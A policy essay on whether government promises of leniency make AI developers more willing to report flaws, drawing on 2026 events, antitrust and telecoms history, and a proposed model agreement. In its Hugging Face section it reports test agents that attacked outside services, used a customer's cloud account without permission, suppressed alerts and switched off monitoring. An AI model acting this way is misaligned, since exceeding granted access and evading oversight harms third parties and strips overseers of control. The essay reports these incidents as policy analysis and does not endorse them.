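Researchers could study price-fixers and air traffic controllers because a promise of protection changed on a known date and someone counted the reports before and after. The same test on AI developers would require companies that had received an assurance, some that later lost it, and a count of what each had reported. It would also require knowing about the flaws that companies did not disclose.

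No frontier developer in the United States has publicly received a promise that officials will not punish it, so none has publicly lost one. The European Union offers a better test. The European Commission's year of leniency for companies that signed its Code of Practice ended on 2 August 2026, and Meta, which refused to sign, never had it. If leniency makes companies candid, the signatories should have told the Commission more than Meta did during that year, and become more guarded afterwards. But companies don't publish what they tell the Commission. They also knew the end date in advance, so the comparison would reveal little about promises that officials withdraw unexpectedly.

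Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well companies kept their pledges, but not how much they feared that assurances would be withdrawn. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of what developers have shared without protection and what happened to them afterwards.

### Government testing grew after its terms changed

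The Trump administration renegotiated the first testing agreements, which gave developers worried about reversals good reason to hold back. Three more developers signed up anyway, and the government's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST.

Changes in the terms evidently did not deter developers from testing. But testing is a low-risk form of disclosure. An evaluation mostly reveals what a model can do, which breaks no law, and the company gets free expert help in return. A developer has much more to lose by reporting that its engineers skipped a safety test it had publicly promised, and the number of evaluations is no guide to how many such reports companies have withheld.

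### The Hugging Face hack and the lawsuit

OpenAI's disclosures in the second half of 2026 were riskier because they concerned its own failures. In July, about 700 agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported a breach, and the following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

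OpenAI had little choice about this first disclosure. It says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the disclosure model, the chance that officials would find out anyway (p) was already close to 100%.

More came out over the next three months:

- The same models had used a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported on 30 July.
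- On 26 August OpenAI published a report in which it admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- By 30 September it had notified 100 organizations that its models had bypassed their security or disrupted their services, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
- In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

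California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that Bonta cited the October report and a later OpenAI paper, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI had provided both documents voluntarily.

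Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but the figures are rare evidence of how much a developer can leave out while publishing detailed reports.

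No court has imposed a penalty, and the case was only three weeks old in early December. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every customer misled about the company's safety practices could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful and to change how it tests models.

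A developer's lawyers could conclude from this that candor is dangerous, since Bonta used OpenAI's own reports as evidence, or that partial candor is dangerous, since he also attacks OpenAI for what it left out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major lab faced the same problem.

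The second lesson is better supported. Bonta's main claims are that OpenAI tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about it, and he could have based both on the hack alone. But OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents appears near the start of his complaint, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed.

OpenAI had no assurance, so nobody reversed one, and a federal agency's promise would not have bound Bonta anyway.

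### Telling the government about weak encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic made a more clearly voluntary disclosure when they told the government about weaknesses in encryption. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, takes a close interest in anyone who finds a faster way to solve them.

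*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies and the administration had been discussing this privately since the summer.

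VandeHei reports that the administration then asked the companies to pause the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report of a similar request. The NSA wanted the two companies to stop and to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA pushed back on these reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Two news organizations reported a request, so there probably was one, but its terms remain in dispute.

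The companies answered on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported promptly.

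### What did telling the government cost?

By reporting the weaknesses, the companies may have lost some control over their research, if they agreed to a pause or to work through a supervised team. They also lost some control over publication. Neither the companies nor the government has said which encryption standards are affected. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how this lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation, including rumors that someone had completely broken widely used systems.

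Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so the later secrecy may reflect the seriousness of the later findings more than pressure from the NSA.

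The greatest potential harm to a developer from sharing information is a delayed release. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not name the models or say whether a company's own report led to any of these decisions. If one did, developers would have a strong reason to describe their models' abilities cautiously.

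None of these consequences is a penalty, and the companies had broken no rule by finding a mathematical weakness, so a promise not to punish them would have been worthless. A developer in this position would want officials to promise something about how they would use the information, for example that they would not delay an unrelated release because of it.

The companies also benefited from disclosing what they knew. The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, and followed it with specific guidelines for moving to newer encryption. VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed this. The White House publicized the joint statement, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised the companies' cooperation.

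Anthropic's decision to report the weaknesses is the best evidence against a strong fear of reversal. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products in March. If bad treatment by the government made developers secretive, Anthropic had more reason than any other developer to stay quiet. Still, OpenAI was also finding weaknesses, so Anthropic could not have expected silence to keep the problem hidden for long, and few companies would want investigators to learn later that they had hidden a threat to the world's banks. A developer that alone knows about an embarrassing flaw in its own model would feel less pressure to report it.

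### Did companies keep their 2023 pledges?

Wang and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence on whether companies do what they voluntarily promise governments. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies that had signed by 31 December 2024, counting only what each company had itself published by then. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

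| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 53% |
| Highest scores | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73% |
| Lowest score | Apple 13% |
| Companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% on average |
| Companies that signed in September 2023 | 45% on average |
| Protecting models from theft | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 companies |
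| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |

(The paper also gives 22.9% as the average for protecting models from theft, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.)

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. The government had only just begun to offer such agreements, so the low number should not be blamed on fear of reversal. Google and Microsoft have signed them since the change of president, which probably brings the number of companies sharing information to four.

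The scores measure published evidence, so they can understate what companies did. Companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company that protects its models well has a good reason not to explain how. The scores can also be too high. Several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio because they do not make any. The evidence stops three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so the study cannot show whether the reversal changed anyone's behavior.

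Companies have also weakened their own safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both companies cited competitors, rather than unreliable officials, to justify the changes.

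In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including on the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, OpenAI did not publish the assessments despite both its own commitment and a legal duty, since California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

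### Sharing with rivals after an assurance disappeared

Sharing between developers comes closer to a real test, because US officials withdrew an assurance that applied to it. Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information or coordinating plans. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally not challenge, such as collaborations whose participants had a combined market share of no more than 20%. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them.

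Developers then shared more with each other. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length, was better aligned with safety goals than its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic also found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, easier to misuse. Both companies thus let a rival publish unflattering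 results about them, but only for publicly available models.

Developers shared more after losing an assurance, but they had probably never relied on it. The Forum's members build most of the leading American models, so their combined market share was almost certainly too large for the 20% safety zone. Telling a rival about a security flaw is also very different from fixing prices, and the cybersecurity law that expires on 11 December exempts some of this sharing from antitrust claims.

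Losing the guidelines would matter more if developers wanted to make an agreement that limited competition, such as jointly delaying their most dangerous models until they had better safeguards. Customers would have fewer products to choose from, which is the kind of effect antitrust law exists to prevent, and a plaintiff could call the agreement a cartel. Developers would need an official assurance before trying this, and the withdrawal gives them a reason to doubt that one would last.

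### Other reasons for openness and silence

Developers had reasons to share that had nothing to do with whether they trusted officials.

| What developers shared | Other reasons to share it | Known cost by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models for government testing | Expert help and goodwill | None |
| Results of testing each other's models | Reputation | None |
| The Hugging Face hack and later incidents | Victims knew or could find out | A class action and a state lawsuit |
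| Weaknesses in encryption | Another developer was finding weaknesses too | A reported request to pause research |

Reputation was especially valuable in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. A company selling shares must also tell investors about its serious risks, so its prospectus may have to include information it would rather keep from a regulator. Duball quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, as saying of the September accord that it was "in our self-interest" for people to feel the company was building safely.

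Fear of lawsuits is the best-documented reason for developers' silence. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when Bonta filed his case. The day after companies signed the White House accord, reports had also surfaced that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. A company facing that many potential opponents would be careful about what it put in writing even if it trusted every assurance. If Bonta described OpenAI's replies to his subpoenas accurately, they are what one would expect from such a company.

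Commercial secrecy also affects what developers share. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Whoever was right, the firings give other employees a reason to share less with outside reviewers, and that reason comes from their employer rather than a regulator.

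Legal duties explain little of the openness so far. California's frontier AI law did not cover the Hugging Face hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so OpenAI did not announce it to comply with that law. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request suggests that OpenAI was not afraid to share information with officials. It was already doing so, and a broader law would make its rivals disclose their incidents too.

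## How could assurances be made more reliable, and what would that cost?

AI developers have told governments a lot without firm protection, so it isn't obvious that officials should make their assurances harder to withdraw. Officials also have good reasons to keep the power to change their minds.

### Why an agency might want to keep its options open

Suppose a federal agency had promised in 2025 not to penalize developers for anything their models did during internal testing. The promise would have looked harmless, because nobody expected a model under test to reach anyone outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. If the agency could not withdraw the promise, other developers could have kept running equally careless tests.

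The public also has no say in most assurances. A company and a few officials settle the terms of a letter, and the people who would be harmed may never hear of it. Writing for Brookings, Raso warns of a "one-way ratchet", in which staff can easily relax a requirement by letter but the agency struggles to restore it. An administration that disliked regulation could issue letters to constrain its successors. The PredictIt ruling did not go that far, but any system that made withdrawal truly hard would create this imbalance.

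Firm safe harbors reward minimal compliance. If passing five named tests guarantees protection, a developer gains no legal benefit from a sixth, even if its engineers think the sixth matters most. The threat of withdrawal should also make companies meet their conditions, but this is a weaker argument for keeping assurances revocable because agencies seldom act on breaches.

Most of these objections concern companies' future conduct. An agency can give up the power to fine a company for past conduct it reported and still keep the power to stop dangerous tests in the future. The public loses less by giving up the fine, since officials might never have learned of the conduct without the report.

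### What an agency can do by itself

**Notice and written reasons.** A notice period gives a company time to adapt, and a duty to give reasons makes it harder for an agency to act arbitrarily. PredictIt got six months' notice but no reasons, and their absence helped it win its injunction. Writing reasons is a small burden on an agency, apart from the risk that a court finds them poor. Notice can be a larger burden, because the agency has to tolerate conduct it now thinks is dangerous. Neither measure helps a company that has already handed over a report.

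An agency could protect companies from retroactive reversal by promising **no penalty for conduct while the assurance stood**. It would give up some fines, including fines on companies that followed the assurance's wording while knowing they were causing harm. An exception for bad faith would let the agency keep some of those fines, but a later official could then argue that a company had acted in bad faith.

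An assurance could last for a fixed term and then be reviewed. The agency could change course at the end of the term without accusing anyone or admitting a mistake. However, it would have to spend staff time on reviews, and protection can lapse because nobody renewed it, as happened to the cybersecurity law.

Protection for a report has to outlast the leniency period in which the report was made. If an agency offers leniency for 12 months and a company reports a violation in month 11, officials could fine the company in month 13 unless the agency has said that reports made during the period stay protected.

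Officials could promise not to use a company's report, or any leads from it, as evidence, but still punish the same conduct if they learned of it elsewhere. Prosecutors do something similar with witnesses they compel to testify. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government must prove its evidence in such cases came from an independent source. Reporting a violation the day before an inspection therefore wouldn't protect a company from punishment for what inspectors found independently. The drawback is that investigators might lose a sound case because they couldn't prove that they never saw the report.

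Companies could report to a body that cannot punish them, as pilots do through a NASA program. The Commerce Department's testing center also has no enforcement powers. But such a body protects companies only if it controls its own files, and the center's staff may now have to share theirs with the White House. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing the process for reporting AI incidents. Michael's department excluded Anthropic from its contracts.

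Under this arrangement, the regulator may not know about a danger it could have stopped, so the separate body needs permission to pass on warnings of immediate harm.

### Binding more than one agency

If four agencies each have an independent 3% chance of acting on a report in any year, the chance that at least one acts within five years is about 46%, compared with 14% for a single agency. A joint assurance addresses this risk, but the most reluctant agency will tend to set its terms, and each agency can still withdraw on its own. In February 2023, the Justice Department withdrew from its joint statement with the FTC on hospital mergers, and the FTC followed in July.

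A contract lets the government go back on an assurance as long as it pays damages, as in *Winstar*. A contract would suit the few developers that already sign testing agreements. The damages could be so large that officials hesitate to act against a real threat, though the contract could cap the amount.

A statute can bind every federal agency, and it is the only option that can also bind states and private litigants. Employers who followed written overtime advice have had this kind of protection since 1947. But legislatures act slowly, and a mistake in a statute remains until they correct it.

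### What made promises credible in telecoms

Telephone companies face a similar problem. Spiller and Tommasi (2004) explain in *The Institutions of Regulation* that a phone company cannot recover the money it has spent on burying cables, so a government can force prices down and the company will keep operating as long as it covers its running costs. Investors who expect this will not pay for the cables. A developer that has filed a safety report is in much the same position as the phone company.

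In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of rules could work as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments. Some countries could restrain officials only with rules so rigid that regulators had little room to adapt.

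The best way to hold officials to a policy depends on the country. Spiller and Tommasi point out that American presidents seldom fully control Congress, so statutes and formal procedures, enforced by courts, can bind officials. A British government usually controls Parliament and can rewrite a statute that constrains it. Britain regulated its phone companies through licenses that worked like contracts, which the government could not change on its own. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute the licenses' credibility to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. By this reasoning, a developer should prefer a statute in the United States and a contract in Britain.

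Jamaica is a test case for how much a contract can do where other restraints on government are weak. In 1988 it gave the company that Cable & Wireless soon controlled 25-year licenses and a guaranteed return of 17.5% to 20% a year after tax. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defended this as a "second-best" solution given the country's institutions. But Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, warned in 1992 that such generous terms might tempt a later government to renegotiate.

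*Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) describes how Jamaican Prime Minister Michael Manley promised in a 1990 letter to strengthen the company's legal rights, in order to get a better price for the government's remaining shares. The government shelved the resulting bill after strong opposition. In 1998, under a later government, a new minister licensed rivals, and the attorney general argued in court that the original licenses were unconstitutional. Meanwhile the FCC, which had promised the company nothing, ordered a cut in what American carriers paid it for calls to Jamaica, from 57.5 cents a minute to 19. In 1999 Cable & Wireless agreed to give up its monopoly in stages.

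Stirton and Lodge conclude that the licenses were never as secure as Levy and Spiller thought. That is fair, but the licenses still had some value because the government had to negotiate, and the company got firmer legal protection against unlicensed rivals in return.

Chile introduced new electricity rules while the state still owned the companies, so that investors could watch how regulators behaved before buying them. An AI agency could build a similar record by first inviting reports of minor flaws and visibly keeping its word.

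### Current proposals for AI

On 12 November 2026, the White House's AI task force recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, adds that the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability explicitly for 12 months, or perhaps longer. A month earlier, the task force had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

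The recommendation protects nobody until an agency acts on it, and accounts differ on whom it would cover. Emergent describes it as applying to AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes it as encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks made with AI. A developer with a flaw in an unreleased model might not be covered.

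*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that developers could get lower penalties or immunity if they find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The proposal excludes some serious or bad-faith cases. Excluding bad-faith cases is easy to defend, but excluding serious ones could remove protection for the reports governments most need.

Other proposals would protect the outsiders who look for flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites two 2024 papers on a safe harbor for researchers, under which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. The company would be giving this assurance, and could withdraw it by rewriting its terms of service. The House draft of June 2026 would shield the auditors of AI developers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Auditors might then write more frankly,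 but they would also have less reason to be careful.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 (unrelated to New York's RAISE Act) would limit lawsuits over AI used in high-stakes professions if developers disclosed how they trained and evaluated their models. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicted that companies would seek more freedom to redact and that public-interest groups would seek faster disclosure.

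An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The worry about minimal compliance is strongest here, because a developer that was careless but not reckless could avoid paying victims if it had published adequate reports. The frontier law that Illinois did enact preserves negligence claims.

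Anthropic has proposed limiting how the government can act on evidence that a model is dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

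A developer could then predict how officials would react to a report, which it cannot do with an ordinary promise of leniency. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) object that companies would decide how many casualties are acceptable. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because officials may need to act on an unreleased model before anyone can say when it would cause harm.

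Some proposals rely on legal duties instead of assurances. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill on federal oversight, would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier version, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should require reports on dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, and protect employees who speak up. A duty that broad would cover the developer with the biological weapons flaw, whom the state laws do not cover.

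### A model assurance

Until such a duty exists, the testing center could offer each developer an agreement like this:

1. If you learn that one of your models could substantially help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, you may report it to the center within 15 days.
2. The agencies that sign this agreement will not penalize you for anything you did before the report and truthfully described in it. This does not cover deliberate harm, or a lapse you have reported before.
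3. The agencies will not use the report to delay any other model. They may restrict this model until you fix it, and they may punish what you do after reporting.
4. The center will share the report only with officials who need it to prevent harm, and they must follow these terms.
5. The agreement lasts three years. The agencies may end it sooner with six months' notice and written reasons.
6. Reports you make before it ends stay protected permanently.
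7. If an agency breaks these terms, the government will repay any penalty and your legal costs.

The heads of the Commerce, Justice and Defense Departments and the FTC would sign the agreement, since staff could not bind their agencies. It does not permit any future conduct, so officials would not need a way to withdraw in an emergency. Its main drawback is that a developer could skip a required test once and avoid a penalty by reporting it.

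A new administration could end the program, but it would have to honor the program's promise about old reports, and a company could cite the agreement in court. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the program ends, and a 10% chance that officials then break the promise. The chance of punishment over five years is about 7%, below the 11% at which silence became the better choice in the earlier example. The agreement would not stop officials from quietly favoring a rival when they award contracts, because the company could rarely prove why it lost.

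The agreement would not protect a developer from a private lawsuit, because federal agencies cannot sign away the rights of victims or of state attorneys general. The politics are also moving toward more lawsuits. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

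Congress could keep the report itself out of court while letting plaintiffs prove the same facts in other ways. It already bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports.

Suppose a developer reports a flaw and discloses that it skipped a test, then releases the model without fixing the flaw, and someone uses the model to kill people. The agencies could punish the release without breaking their promise, because it came after the report, but they could not punish the skipped test.

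Officials would come under great pressure to break the promise anyway, especially if they had read the report and done nothing, since blaming the company would draw attention away from their own failure. The repayment clause would make breaking the promise more expensive, but a large department could easily afford it. Canceling protection after any serious accident would spare officials this conflict, but developers would have no protection in the case that worries them most, and fewer would report.
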